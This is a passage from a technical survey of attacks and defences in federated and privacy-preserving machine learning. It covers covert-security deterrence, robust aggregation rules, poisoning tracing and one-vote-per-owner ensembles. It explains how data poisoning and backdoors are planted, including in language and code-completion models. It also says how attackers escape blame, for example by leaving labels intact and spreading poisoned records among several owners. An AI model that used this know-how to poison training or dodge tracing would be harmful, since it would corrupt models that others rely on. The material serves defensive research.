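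Fake clients raise a similar question. To show how easily people create fake accounts, Farhadkhani and colleagues cite the roughly 6 billion that Facebook removed in 2019. *Back to the Drawing Board* assumes that a serious operator checks that its clients are real devices, and recommends that an operator facing millions of fake accounts fix that problem before trying federated learning. For a federation that anyone can join from a web browser, $K$ is close to zero.

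### Insiders and suppliers in small federations

The argument that attackers make up only a small percentage of clients does not apply to federations of organisations. In a federation of ten hospitals, a single attacker is 10% of the clients, which exceeds every limit that these studies call realistic for phones.

Researchers rely on contracts against such attackers, although Bi and colleagues write only that contracts make malicious organisations less likely. *Back to the Drawing Board* calls false updates between organisations impractical and adds that professionals maintain the computers. An outsider would have to stay inside a bank's systems for a long time, whereas in most data breaches the intruders stay briefly and only steal information.

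That reasoning is sound for outsiders but weak for insiders, who already have lasting access. A contract makes the hospital liable, but the technician risks dismissal or prosecution only if someone traces the sabotage. The attack can also be brief if the technician knows the schedule and waits for the final round.

Organisations also collect data from people who have signed no agreement with them. *Back to the Drawing Board* simulated 50 organisations, some of whose customers supplied false data, and found no effect on overall accuracy, even with plain averaging. But an outsider who wants one particular wrong answer needs far less data than one who wants general failure. In the language-model experiments of Zhao and colleagues, a backdoor began to appear once about 2% of the examples were poisoned. The companies in that scenario gather training text from users' conversations and third-party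 collections, so a supplier of text can reach all of them without joining the federation. Excluding dishonest members wouldn't prevent this attack, because all the members are honest.

### Workers who are paid for each contribution

In a paid training network such as DICE, the blockchain scheme of Lin and colleagues, workers have no interest of their own in the model's accuracy, so payment has to give them one. The requester, who wants the model, deposits the reward with a smart contract, a program that runs on the blockchain and pays out automatically. Validators test each worker's update on validation data and reject it if the resulting model scores below a threshold that changes as training progresses. A worker found to be malicious gets nothing for the round.

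Accepted workers share a fixed sum. With the default base weight of 1, worker $i$'s share is proportional to

$$1 + \gamma\,\frac{q_i}{\sum_j q_j}$$

where $q_i$ is the worker's contribution score and $\gamma$ sets how much quality counts. Suppose ten workers share 1,000 tokens, and one contributes half as much as each of the others. At $\gamma = 1$, that worker receives 95.7 tokens and the others 100.5 each, so halving the contribution costs less than 5% of the pay. At $\gamma = 10$ the amounts are 76.3 and 102.6. Unless $\gamma$ is large, workers have a strong reason to pass the threshold and little reason to do better.

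The obvious temptation is to free ride by copying another worker's update. If the fee is $R$, honest training costs $k$, and validators reject a copied update with probability $r$, copying pays when

$$k > rR$$

If the fee is 100 and training costs 40, a worker earns more on average by copying unless validators reject at least 40% of copies. This assumes that copying is free, that validators accept all honest work, and that a rejected worker loses only the fee.

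The harm to the model is small. If one of the ten hospitals in the example stays away, the expected squared error rises from 0.1 to 0.111. If it copies another hospital's estimate instead, that estimate counts twice and the error rises to 0.12. Copying is therefore slightly worse than staying away, and the requester also pays for it. To make recycling harder, validators in DICE also require at least one layer of an update to differ in size from that layer's past updates.

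A worker who wants only the fee has less reason to poison the model, because a damaging update is more likely to fail the test. But the fee gives the worker a reason to pass the test, not to produce a good model. The smart contract records the validation data with the other task details, so a worker who can read that data could train on it directly. A rival of the requester could also offer a worker more to poison the model than the fee the worker stands to lose.

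Payment can also create new reasons to misbehave. Validators in DICE earn more for completing more checks, so some might start disputes on purpose to gain time for extra paid work. Lin and colleagues therefore penalise validators who do this.

### The record of real incidents

None of these studies documents a real attack on a working federation by a hijacker, a fake-client operator, an insider, a data supplier or a paid worker. Mouri and colleagues describe a hypothetical scenario in which malware poisons Gboard. The real malware they cite, such as Triada and Joker on Android phones and Stuxnet in industrial equipment, shows that attackers can quietly infect chosen devices, but their account of it doesn't involve federated learning. The closest real cases that Farhadkhani and colleagues mention are fake reviews and other fake activity meant to influence online platforms' algorithms.

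The absence of reported cases is weak evidence that nobody has tried. *Back to the Drawing Board* observes that a company has no reliable benchmark for the accuracy its model should reach. If a model would have reached 85% accuracy but poisoning keeps it at 80%, the company may believe that 80% is the best its data allow.

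## Would a participant who deviates be caught?

A careful participant could often avoid being caught. Organisations have reputations to lose, but a passively secure protocol has no step that checks for cheating. A cheater is then exposed only if somebody notices that the finished model is wrong, works out who caused it and convinces others. In experiments on private training, a dishonest party could plant backdoors that lowered accuracy by only a few per cent.

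### How likely exposure must be

Whether a covert adversary cheats depends on the deterrence factor $\varepsilon$, the chance of exposure that a protocol guarantees. Let $G$ be what a party gains by cheating undetected and $L$ what it loses if caught, both compared with behaving honestly. If a caught cheat gains nothing, the average return from cheating is

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,G - \varepsilon L$$

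This is zero or less, so that cheating does not pay, when

$$\varepsilon \ge \frac{G}{G+L}$$

Asharov and Orlandi, in *Calling out Cheaters* (2012), derive essentially the same condition, though it is slightly weaker than the earlier $pL > G$, which assumed that a caught cheat keeps its gain. Aumann and Lindell define both situations. In one version of their model, the cheat receives the other parties' inputs whether or not they catch it. In the strongest version, a caught cheat learns nothing.

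Suppose a payment company could use a partner's customer data to earn an extra $2 million, and exposure would cost it $6 million in lost contracts. If exposure also denies it the data, a 25% chance of being caught is enough to deter it. If it keeps the data, the chance must be at least 33%. The difference grows as the gain approaches the loss:

| Gain | Loss if caught | Chance needed if a caught cheat gains nothing | Chance needed if it keeps its gain |
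|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million | $18 million | 10% | 11% |
| $2 million | $6 million | 25% | 33% |
| $6 million | $6 million | 50% | 100% |
| $12 million | $6 million | 67% | No chance is high enough |

A covertly secure protocol achieves its $\varepsilon$ through surprise inspections. In Aumann and Lindell's two-party protocol, one party encrypts the whole calculation and sends it to the other, who runs it. A dishonest sender could encrypt a different calculation. The sender therefore has to supply $\ell$ encrypted copies, and the receiver opens all but one to check them, then uses the remaining copy. A single false copy escapes inspection with probability $1/\ell$. A second safeguard splits each bit of input into $m$ random pieces, and together they give

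$$\varepsilon = \left(1-\frac{1}{\ell}\right)\left(1-2^{-m+1}\right)$$

The chance of exposure is one half with $\ell = m = 3$ and about 90% with $\ell = m = 10$, but the larger setting requires the parties to send roughly ten times as much data as in the passive protocol. *ECHO* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies covert security to machine learning with three computing parties, where a typical detection rate would be 50%.

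A passively secure protocol doesn't guarantee any chance $\varepsilon$ of catching a cheat. Asharov and Orlandi note that its guarantee holds only if all parties follow the protocol. The threshold $G/(G+L)$ is above zero whenever there is anything to gain, so no reputation is valuable enough to deter a cheat who is certain to escape. Jin and colleagues rely on reputational and legal consequences to keep their three servers honest, but the chance of exposure this requires must come from outside their passive protocol.

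Even covert security covers only cheating in the calculation, so the protocol will not expose a hospital that submits false scans.

### When only one partner knows

The size of $L$ depends on who finds out. In Aumann and Lindell's model, an honest party learns that its partner cheated but may be unable to prove it. Asharov and Orlandi point out that the honest party could have made up the whole record of the exchange, so an outsider cannot distinguish a real accusation from a false one. In their example, a powerful company that cheats a private citizen loses only that person's trust, because nobody else has reason to believe the accusation.

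If every party signed its messages, the victim would have some evidence, but a cheat that realises the next check will expose it could stop responding, leaving its partner without signed proof. The victim might also have to reveal its own private data to explain the signed messages to a judge. Asharov and Orlandi's protocol makes a party commit to its answers to every possible check before it can learn which one its partner has chosen. It also produces a certificate of cheating that anyone can verify and that reveals nothing about the victim's data. With such a certificate, $L$ includes public disgrace and perhaps a lawsuit, so a smaller $\varepsilon$ is enough.

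Public disgrace matters little to a participant who can return under another name. For such settings, Faust, Hazay and colleagues, in *Financially Backed Covert Security* (2022), require every party to pay a deposit in advance, which a program on a blockchain destroys if someone proves that the party cheated. Rearranging the deterrence condition shows how large the deposit must be for someone with no reputation to lose:

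$$L \ge G\,\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

The deposit has to equal the possible gain at $\varepsilon = 1/2$ and nine times the gain at $\varepsilon = 0.1$. The deposit may be hard to set for a training run because nobody knows in advance what a rival's data are worth.

### Cheating in a passively secure training run

Jagielski and colleagues tested the reputation argument on models trained under passively secure MPC. The attacker controls a computing party and wants to avoid suspicion. It sees only its own shares, so it cannot read the records or the model's weights.

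Training consists largely of additions and multiplications, and under a passive protocol a dishonest party can add an error of its choice to a product without seeing the numbers. The other parties receive shares that look as random as usual. Because the training program is public, the attacker knows what each multiplication is for and can target particular steps. It can also tune the attack offline beforehand to keep the expected loss of accuracy below a chosen limit, though doing this well would presumably require data similar to the real training data.

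On linear models, the backdoors worked almost every time, and accuracy fell by at most 2.3% on average. On small neural networks, accuracy fell by at most 4% on average. Other attacks made membership inference between 2 and 40 times as effective. Tramèr and colleagues achieved similar aims by adding falsified records to the training data. This attacker needs no records in the training set, so a company hired only to run one of the servers could carry out the attack.

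A third kind of attack reconstructed exact training data but was impossible to miss, because it reduced the model's accuracy to 10%, the accuracy of random guessing on a task with ten equally common classes.

Jagielski and colleagues conclude that an active attacker can do all this with almost no risk of detection. Their experiments support this better for some attacks than for others. The reconstruction attack is an obvious exception, and another attack lowered accuracy by 8% on one dataset, which an attentive partner might well question. The models were also small, so the results don't show how large networks would respond to such errors. This matters less under MPC, where training is so slow that people mostly use small models. Jin and colleagues write that it was previously infeasible to train ResNet-18, an image classifier of modest size by current standards, entirely under MPC.

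The attacks also ran in a simulator that used unencrypted numbers and added the errors a dishonest party could introduce. This is a reasonable way to measure the effect on the model, since the algebra is the same, but it does not test whether an attacker could carry out the attack in working software without causing a crash or an odd delay that somebody might investigate.

Parties could improve their chances by checking some of the work. If they verify each step with probability $\alpha$ and the attacker tampers with $p$ steps, the attack escapes with probability

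$$(1-\alpha)^p$$

When the parties check 1% of steps, an attacker who tampers with ten steps escapes 90% of the time, but one who tampers with 500 escapes less than 1% of the time. A 25% risk of being caught would deter the payment company in the first example, so it could tamper with at most 28 steps. Spot checks therefore work best against attacks that need many errors. Passive protocols don't include spot checks, so the finished model is the main evidence of tampering.

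### What an accuracy test can show

An accuracy test is uncertain because the choice of test records involves chance and because the tester doesn't know what accuracy honest training would have achieved. A large test set nearly removes the first source of uncertainty. Jagielski and colleagues used test sets of 20,000 records. At that size, the measured accuracy of a model that is 90% accurate falls within about 0.4 percentage points of the true figure 95% of the time, so a loss of 2.3 points would be clear against a known baseline. With 500 test records, the margin is 2.6 points, and the same loss could be due to chance.

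The second uncertainty, the missing benchmark that *Back to the Drawing Board* points out, is harder to reduce. A hospital can train on its own records, but this gives it only a minimum that the joint model ought to beat. Suppose its own model reaches 84% and the joint model 88%. The hospital will probably be pleased, even if honest training would have reached 92%. The partners could train a second time and compare the results, but a dishonest party can cheat the same way in both runs.

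As a rough example, suppose the partners expect an accuracy of about 90% but know their guess could be off by a few points. Honest results would then follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 points. The partners decide to investigate any result below 84%.

| Accuracy lost to the attack | Chance of an investigation |
|---|---|
| None | 2% |
| 2.3 points | 11% |
| 4 points | 25% |
| 8 points | 75% |

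An investigation would not necessarily expose a cheater. If one run in 20 were attacked and each attack lowered the result by 2.3 points, about four in five investigations would concern honest runs. Partners who knew this would hesitate to accuse anyone, especially since a software bug or badly labelled data can also produce a poor result. Aumann and Lindell describe the same difficulty with a party that should toss a fair coin but reports heads too often. The party is cheating, but heads in any single run doesn't prove it. They therefore require the protocol to detect cheating and identify the cheater.

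The test also doesn't directly measure the effects of some attacks. Ordinary test records don't contain a backdoor's trigger, so the partners can observe only the backdoor's side effects. A small loss of accuracy is an even weaker sign that someone has used the model to find out whose records were in the training data.

Partners would notice an accuracy of 10% after a reconstruction attack, but by the time they test the model, the attacker may already have extracted the data from it. The last column of the first table covers this situation, in which a cheat keeps its gain even if it is caught. The attacker may not be caught at all, because the partners can't tell from a ruined model which party ruined it. They could measure accuracy while the model is still hidden and refuse to reveal a bad one, but under a passive protocol, a dishonest party could add an error to the accuracy figure too.

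Unlike data theft, planting a backdoor benefits the attacker only later. If the partners discover the backdoor and withdraw the model, the attacker loses most of what it hoped to gain. Reputation is therefore a better deterrent against backdoors than against data theft, provided that someone can trace the backdoor to its source.

### Tracing an error to a data owner

Investigators may get a better clue once the model is in use. If it makes a suspicious mistake, *UTrace* can estimate which data owner's records caused it. The method works on models trained under MPC, where nobody can inspect the records directly.

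During training, the computing parties save several intermediate versions of the model, along with compressed gradients for every training record. When someone reports a mistake, they compute the gradient that would train the model to give that wrong answer. They then compare it with the saved gradient of each record. For two gradients $g$ and $h$, the comparison is

$$\frac{g\cdot h}{\|g\|\,\|h\|}$$

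which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Suppose the mistake has the gradient (3, 4). A record with the gradient (6, 8) scores 1, because training on it pushed the model straight towards the wrong answer. A record with the gradient (4, −3) scores 0 and had no such effect. *UTrace* adds up each record's scores over the saved versions and averages the highest-scoring records of each owner, typically 32. Using only the highest scores prevents an owner from hiding a few poisoned records among thousands of good ones.

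An older method, Camel, approximately removes one owner's data from the model and checks whether the mistake disappears. That fails if two owners submit the same poisoned records, because removing either set leaves the other. The gradient comparison avoids this because a record's score doesn't depend on how many copies exist.

In tests with ten owners and the same colour photographs that Tramèr and colleagues used, *UTrace* accused owners whose scores passed a threshold set to flag about 0.1% of innocent ones. The table shows the share of guilty owners it accused:

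| Attack | One guilty owner | Four guilty owners |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor with a fixed pattern and false labels | 99.8% | 95.5% |
| False labels on one group of similar images | 72.2% | 24.0% |
| Backdoor planted with correctly labelled images | 35.3% | 0.2% |
| One chosen mistake, planted with correctly labelled images | 50.0% | 0% |

Attackers are therefore more likely to avoid blame if they leave the labels alone, alter the images slightly and spread the work among several owners. The method still gives investigators a lead, because a guilty owner ranked first every time in the attack on the last line. With four guilty owners, however, none scored high enough to be accused.

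False accusations add up if investigators trace many errors. Suppose each innocent owner has a 0.1% chance of being flagged for each ordinary error. A service with ten owners that traces 1,000 such errors will make about ten false accusations. Each one could have legal consequences, so a federation that relied on tracing would need further evidence before acting.

Tracing also requires a lot of preparation. For the photographs, the parties needed 374 hours of advance computation under a passive protocol and 1,372 hours under an active one. On a fast local network, tracing a single mistake then took less than a minute under the passive protocol and about three and a half minutes under the active one. On a simulated long-distance network, it took nearly two hours and about six hours. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026), which studies poisoned code-completion models, notes that methods for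 tracing malicious clients in federated learning also typically assume that gradients have been stored.

*UTrace* works only if most data owners are honest and someone notices the model's mistake. A bank that lends to applicants with a backdoor's trigger might blame the defaults on bad luck and never report them. The method also ranks only data owners, so if a server planted the backdoor by adding errors to multiplications, as in the study by Jagielski and colleagues, no training record caused it. Investigators might find nothing, or pursue whichever innocent owner scored highest.

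### Blame when individual updates are hidden

In federated learning, a server that keeps every client's updates can search them for the source of a problem. Secure aggregation prevents this. *FedAttr* (2026) describes a case with language models in which some clients have trained on documents they had no licence to use, but the server can access only sums of updates over groups above a minimum size.

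Overlapping groups can narrow the search for a client that deviates. Suppose 16 clients are arranged in a four-by-four square, and the server sees the sum of the updates in each row and each column. If one client sends a visibly harmful update, one row and one column will look wrong, and the client where they cross is responsible. The server still can't calculate any individual update from these eight sums. If two clients in different rows and columns send harmful updates, the server will suspect four clients, two of them honest. *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (2026) cites a system called FedGT that uses this kind of group testing. Smaller groups make it easier to identify who is responsible but hide each client among fewer others, and a subtle backdoor may not make any sum look wrong.

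Anonymity makes it even harder to assign blame. If clients can join a round without revealing which member they are, ten rejected updates could come from ten clients that each made one mistake or from one persistent cheat. *VeilFL* (Mishra, Abidin and Preneel, 2026) proposes identifying clients in two stages. Two servers check that each hidden update stays within a size limit. When they reject an update, or detect that a client has submitted twice in a round, a committee reveals a code that links the fault to others by the same client without identifying the client. A second committee can identify the client only after a set number of linked faults.

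The delay protects honest clients, whose updates can exceed the limit by accident. Suppose this happens in one round out of 1,000, and a client takes part in 1,000 rounds. The client would have a 63% chance of losing its anonymity if one fault were enough to identify it, but about a 0.4% chance if it took five. With a threshold of five, a cheat could commit four faults without being identified, but the servers would still keep those updates out of the model.

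The extra cryptography takes only a few milliseconds per update. However, the system relies on both servers following the protocol, and it isn't designed to catch harmful updates within the size limit. A client that keeps its poisoned updates within that limit can therefore stay anonymous indefinitely.

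## What protects a federation when the passive assumption is dropped, and at what cost?

No single protection covers everything an active adversary can do. Rules that filter out unusual updates limit sabotage, but they also discard updates from honest clients with unusual data. Cryptography can guarantee that servers combine the updates correctly, but not that the data behind them are genuine. Voting among separately trained models limits each data owner to one vote, but every owner then needs enough data to train a useful model alone. Payments can make honesty worthwhile for participants who care about the model, but they do little against an attacker with another source of income.

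### The median and Krum on five updates

Suppose five hospitals send updates of 0.8, 1.0, 1.1, 1.5 and −20 for one weight, and the last comes from a saboteur. The plain average is −3.12, although the honest updates average 1.1. The median is 1.0. In a model with many weights, the server takes the median of each weight separately. A related rule, the trimmed mean, drops the highest and lowest values and averages the rest, which gives 0.97.

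Krum compares whole updates. With $n$ clients, of whom at most $f$ are attackers, it gives each update $u_i$ the score

$$\text{score}(u_i) = \sum_{j \in \mathcal{N}_i} \|u_i - u_j\|^2$$

where $\mathcal{N}_i$ contains the $n-f-2$ other updates closest to $u_i$. The server then uses only the update with the lowest score. With five clients and one attacker, each score covers the two nearest updates:

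| Update | Squared distances to the two nearest | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.04 and 0.09 | 0.13 |
| 1.0 | 0.01 and 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 1.1 | 0.01 and 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 1.5 | 0.16 and 0.25 | 0.41 |
| −20 | 432.64 and 441 | 873.64 |

Krum selects the update of 1.0 and discards the updates from the other three honest hospitals. Multi-Krum averages the $n-f$ updates with the lowest scores, which here gives 1.1, the average of the honest updates.

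Relying on one client's update can reduce accuracy more than the attack would. In *A Bayesian Incentive Mechanism for Poison-Resilient Federated Learning*, Commey, Sarpong and colleagues (2025) trained image classifiers with 100 clients who held different mixes of classes. The attackers changed every label to the next class.

| Share of attackers | Digits: plain average | Digits: Krum | Clothing: plain average | Clothing: Krum |
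|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 95.3% | 85.3% | 80.7% | 73.7% |
| 40% | 87.1% | 87.2% | 78.6% | 69.0% |
| 50% | 43.5% | 81.6% | 35.4% | 0.3% |

With 30% attackers, the server would have done better with no defence. The 0.3% accuracy in the last row is far below the 10% expected from guessing, which suggests that Krum picked the attackers' updates and the model learned their shifted labels. Krum relies on honest clients being the majority.

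Robust aggregation rules did better in other tests. In *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning*, Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues (2026) ran six attacks on three datasets. Compared with plain averaging under no attack, the median lost 2.8 points of accuracy on average and Krum lost 4.1, though Krum had the advantage of being given the exact number of attackers. But the median failed badly against the XFED attack of Mouri and colleagues, so a rule's average performance against known attacks is a poor guide to what a new attack could do.

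### Filtering out what there is to learn

If a children's hospital with an honest update of 3 takes the saboteur's place, the median becomes 1.1 and Krum still picks 1.0, so the model learns almost nothing about children. Neither rule can distinguish an attack from an honest update based on unusual patients.

Raynal and Troncoso (2024), in *On the Conflict between Robustness and Learning in Collaborative Machine Learning*, argue that better filters can't remove this problem. They divide most existing rules into two classes. One class, distance-based rules, measures how far an update lies from some reference point. Examples are Krum and limits on the size of updates. If the server uses 1.1 as its reference and wants to accept the children's hospital's update, it must tolerate a distance of 1.9, so it will also accept −0.8 from a saboteur. In general, a rule that lets participants learn from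 one another must allow manipulation of the same order of magnitude.

Behaviour-based rules test what an update does to the model. One such rule builds the model with and without the update, measures both error rates on test data, and rejects the updates that raise the error most. An ideal test would find the model's worst error on any input it might receive, but no participant knows all those inputs. A general hospital that treats no children can't check whether an update from a children's hospital is right. If it had enough children's records to check, it would have much less to learn from the update. Raynal and Troncoso prove that the quality of a participant's test is inversely proportional to what it can learn from the others, so the participants who gain most from a federation are the easiest to deceive.

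FLTrust, the one defence that held up against XFED in the tests by Mouri and colleagues, has the same difficulty. The server trains its own update $u_0$ on a small clean dataset and gives each client's update $u_i$ the weight

$$w_i = \max\{0, \cos(u_i, u_0)\}$$

after scaling it to the size of $u_0$. An honest update that teaches the model something unrelated to the server's data may be at right angles to $u_0$ and so get a weight of zero.

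A limit on update size leaves one attacker with little influence among 1,000 phones, but one attacker among five hospitals can still move the average by up to a fifth of the limit. Raynal and Troncoso suggest the remaining risk may be acceptable in advertising, but perhaps not in medicine or self-driving cars. Their analysis leaves out malicious servers, which can ignore the limit.

### Comparing updates that nobody can read

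Secure aggregation gives the server only the sum of the updates, whereas the median and Krum have to compare individual updates. Adding encrypted numbers takes fairly little computation, but comparing or sorting them takes much more. Many private systems therefore only check that each update is within a size limit, which doesn't require comparing clients with one another.

*PRoVeFL* avoids part of this overhead by multiplying every update by the same secret random number $r$. If $r = 7$, updates of 1.0 and 1.1 become 7.0 and 7.7, and the squared distance between them rises from 0.01 to 0.49. Every squared distance grows by the same factor of 49, so Krum's ranking stays the same. The servers decrypt only the scaled distances and finish the comparison with ordinary arithmetic, so they learn how the distances compare but not the updates. They also check one another's calculations, so one honest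 server is enough to stop a false result.

The traffic depends heavily on the rule. With two servers and a model of 100,000 weights, *PRoVeFL* reports these totals in gigabytes:

| Clients | Size limit | FLTrust | Trimmed mean | Krum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.005 | 0.026 | 0.061 | 0.110 |
| 50 | 0.005 | 0.132 | 0.824 | 3.220 |
| 100 | 0.005 | 0.263 | 2.257 | 13.030 |
| 200 | 0.005 | 0.527 | 5.924 | 26.180 |

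Krum requires the distance between every pair of clients, which means 45 distances for ten clients and 19,900 for 200. Even Krum is practical for ten hospitals. For hundreds of clients, the size limit requires about 5,000 times less traffic than Krum, which is why it is popular despite how much it lets through.

Older systems are slower even with the simple check, which limits each weight. When 200 clients trained a model of 500,000 weights with this check, *PRoVeFL* needed 0.7 seconds and 20 megabytes per client. ELSA, an earlier two-server system, needed 38 seconds and 258 megabytes. All these tests ran on one large machine.

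A federation can also do without a fixed server. In *Robust and Actively Secure Serverless Collaborative Learning*, Franzese, Dziedzic and colleagues (2023) use the example of competing banks building a fraud detector, and assume that the banks will break the protocol whenever it benefits them. The participants choose a random committee, large enough that most of its members are almost certainly honest. Each participant splits its update into shares for the committee and proves that the update has the required form. The committee then applies a robust rule under actively secure MPC. With 1,000 participants and 100,000 weights, this took about 46 seconds of processor time per round. At that rate, 500 rounds would take more than six hours, excluding network delays. The basic version also requires participants to stay online throughout, which is easier for banks than for phones.

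### Proving that the server applied the filter

If clients are willing to show their updates to the server, they may still want proof that it treated them fairly. Lesaignoux and colleagues designed a system for this purpose that relies on two cryptographic tools. A commitment works like a sealed envelope, because its contents stay hidden and the sender can't change them later. A zero-knowledge proof convinces others that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Each round has four steps:

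1. Every client publishes commitments to its update and privately sends the update itself to the server.
2. The server adds up the updates, after scaling them to equal length, and calculates the cosine between each one and the total.
3. It discards updates whose cosine falls below a threshold and averages the rest.
4. It publishes proofs that it did all of this correctly with every client's committed update.

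The proofs don't reveal which updates the server rejected, or how many, so an attacker can't use rejections to learn how close to the threshold it can go.

Lesaignoux and colleagues avoided the median and Krum because both take a lot of computation to prove. A private calculation has to take the same steps whatever the data are, since a shortcut would reveal something about them, so every sort and comparison takes as long as the worst case. Their simpler filter lost 2.7 points of accuracy on average, slightly less than the median did. An earlier design by some of the same researchers, with steps that are impractical to prove, lost only 1.8, so making the filter provable lost about 0.9 points in these experiments. The filter had the most trouble with an attack called Min-Sum. When 40% of clients were attackers, it classified about 81% of clients correctly.

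Producing and checking the proofs took minutes and required hundreds of megabytes of storage. At five minutes a round, the proofs would add two and a half hours to 30 rounds of training and almost 42 hours to 500 rounds. Hospitals that spend months collecting scans might accept that delay. They would still have to trust the server with their privacy, because it reads every update.

### Why poisoned data pass every check

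Proofs don't remove the problem of false data. A hospital can label tumours as healthy, commit to these records and train on them, then truthfully prove that its update came from the committed data. It can also prove that its model makes few errors on that data, since the model has learned the false labels.

The framework in *PoCoFL* (George, Mishra and Abidin, 2026) lets clients prove that they followed agreed policies, such as keeping a model's loss on their own data below a set level. The proofs cover the data a client committed to, but *PoCoFL* states explicitly that they don't show those data are genuine or representative. A federation could have members register their datasets when they join, which would stop a hospital from inventing new records for each round. But a hospital that registers false records at the start can go on using them.

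*SafeNet* (Chaudhari, Jagielski and Oprea, 2022) tested a backdoor attack on models trained under MPC. Twenty data owners trained a classifier to distinguish the handwritten digits 1 and 7. The servers followed the training program faithfully, but one owner added 100 images with a white pixel in the corner and the wrong label. The resulting backdoor worked on every test image with that pixel. Results were similar under all four protocols tested, including two that guard against an active server.

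### One vote per owner

*SafeNet* limits the damage by never mixing the owners' data. Each owner trains a model alone, then splits the model and some test records into shares for the servers. Under MPC, the servers measure each model's accuracy on everyone's test records and remove those that fall below a threshold. To classify a new input, they run all the remaining models and take a majority vote, so each owner controls at most one vote, whatever model it submits.

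The number of dishonest owners a vote can withstand follows from simple arithmetic. If 14 of 20 models predict "tumour" and six predict "healthy", three dishonest owners who switch sides leave the result at 11 to 9. A fourth makes it a tie. More generally, suppose $t$ of $m$ owners are dishonest and each honest model is wrong with probability $p$. The honest models cast about $(m-t)(1-p)$ correct votes, and these form a majority if

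$$t < \frac{m(1-2p)}{2(1-p)}$$

With 20 owners, the vote tolerates eight dishonest ones if honest models are wrong 10% of the time, five if they are wrong 30% of the time, and none if they are wrong 50% of the time. The calculation assumes that honest models make independent errors, which is optimistic when they all misclassify the same difficult images.

In the digit test, *SafeNet* cut the backdoor's success rate from 100% to zero, and the rate stayed at zero with as many as nine poisoned owners. *SafeNet* worked less well against an attack on 100 particular clothing images that were already difficult for the models to classify. With a single poisoned owner, the attack still produced the desired answer on 32% of them, compared with 100% under ordinary MPC training. Some of those mistakes would have happened without an attack.

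This protection can also save time, because the slow cryptographic part no longer includes training. For a clothing classifier with actively secure MPC among four servers, Chaudhari and colleagues measured:

| | Ordinary training, ten passes over the data | *SafeNet* |
|---|---|---|
| Time under MPC | 13,925 seconds | 356 seconds |
| Traffic | 2,803 GB | 76 GB |
| Time per prediction | 3.5 milliseconds | 26 milliseconds |
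| Accuracy with one poisoned owner | 84.1% | 84.4% |

The times exclude training on the owners' own computers. Predictions are slower because the servers must run every model. If all the owners start from the same public model and retrain only its last layer, the servers can do most of the work once for all the models, and predictions take only 1.6 times as long as with a single model.

The main weakness is that each model learns from only one owner's data. On colour photographs, the vote was 62.8% accurate, compared with 65% for a model trained on the combined data. The guaranteed accuracy fell to 51.9% if one of the ten owners was dishonest in the worst possible way, and to 39.8% if two were. Accuracy also drops as the owners' data differ more, and the accuracy threshold can exclude an honest owner with unusual records, as Krum does. Small hospitals studying a rare disease may be unable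 to train useful models alone, and voting offers no protection if the models are wrong half the time.

Separate training also helps protect privacy. No server sends models for the owners to train on, so a server can't alter a model to extract their records. Replacing one owner's model changes at most two of the vote counts for a prediction, each by one. The servers can therefore add a modest amount of random noise to the counts to give each owner's entire dataset differential privacy for that prediction.

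### A fine for distance from the average

Dishonest participants can also be made to pay for the harm they do. In the competition that Dorner and colleagues analyse, a saboteur adds noise to its own message, subtracts it from the result, and gains from its rivals' errors. Their remedy is to fine each participant according to how far its message $m_i$ lies from the average $\bar m$, and to share the money among the others:

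$$p_i = C\,\|m_i - \bar m\|^2 - \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i} C\,\|m_j - \bar m\|^2$$

The server can calculate this from the messages alone. It keeps no money, and if participants have similar data and are all honest, each one's expected payment is zero.

The smallest effective $C$ follows from comparing the fine with the gain. If one participant adds a random perturbation $d$, its message moves away from the average by $(1-1/N)\,d$, and every other message by $d/N$. Its expected payment therefore rises by

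$$C\,\frac{(N-1)^2-1}{N^2}\,\mathbb{E}\|d\|^2$$

Its rivals' expected squared error rises by $\mathbb{E}\|d\|^2/N^2$, which is what it gains. Honesty is the better choice if

$$C > \frac{1}{(N-1)^2-1}$$

The threshold is 1/80, or 0.0125, for ten hospitals. It rises to 1/3 for three, because each participant then has more influence on the average. In the example of recovery times, adding or subtracting ten days at random raised the rivals' error by 1. The expected fine for this is $80C$, or 1.6 if $C$ is 0.02.

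To set the fine in dollars, the federation needs to know how much sabotage is worth to a participant. If a hospital would pay $10,000 to raise its rivals' average squared error by one, the fine must exceed $125 for each squared day of distance from the average. The rule is also weaker if many participants collude, since they can pull the average towards themselves and reduce their own fines.

For training over many rounds, Dorner and colleagues prove that large enough fines keep the noise below any chosen level, provided the loss has a single minimum and the other assumptions of their analysis hold. They also tested neural networks, which don't meet the single-minimum condition, on FeMNIST's handwritten characters and on tweets. In both cases, near-zero noise became the most profitable choice once $C$ was high enough.

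On FeMNIST, a $C$ of 0.00005 was enough to make the strongest noise tested unprofitable. Even at four times that level, 90% of honest writers paid less than 0.006, about a seventh of the increase in the model's loss caused by that noise. The tweets required higher fines. At the highest level tested, honest participants at the 90th percentile paid 0.034, more than two-fifths of the increase in loss caused by noise of level 5. Honest people can therefore pay noticeable amounts because their data differ from the average.

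For example, the specialist hospital with unusually difficult cases should expect to pay $12.8C$ every time, because its honest report lies about 3.6 days from the average and the others lie 0.4 days from it. Dorner and colleagues warn that such participants may stay away, although their data is often the most useful for training a model, and recommend keeping $C$ as low as possible and fining only firms, not individuals.

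### Punishing with a worse model

For federations that can't use money, Dorner and colleagues propose that the server add noise to the result it sends back to each client, in proportion to the distance between that client's message and the average. A saboteur can't subtract this noise because it doesn't know how much was added.

The original version of this result, Theorem 5.2, contained an error. Dorner and colleagues discovered it when they used a language model to try to formalise the paper in Lean, a program that checks proofs. A participant that relies entirely on its own data doesn't care how noisy the server's answer is. It can send unlimited noise, ruin everyone else's estimate, and lose nothing further itself. The corrected theorem therefore assumes that every participant gives its own estimate a weight $\beta$ below

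$$1 - \frac{1}{\sqrt{C\lambda\,(N-1)^2(1+C)}}$$

where $\lambda$ is the value it places on its own accuracy relative to its rivals' errors. A higher $C$ moves this limit closer to 1, but honest participants also receive noisier results, since their messages never match the average exactly. For ten hospitals with $\lambda = 1$ and an error of 1 when working alone, the formulas give:

| $C$ | Weight on own estimate must stay below | Honest hospitals' error |
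|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 22% | 0.12 |
| 0.1 | 66% | 0.18 |
| 1 | 92% | 0.55 |

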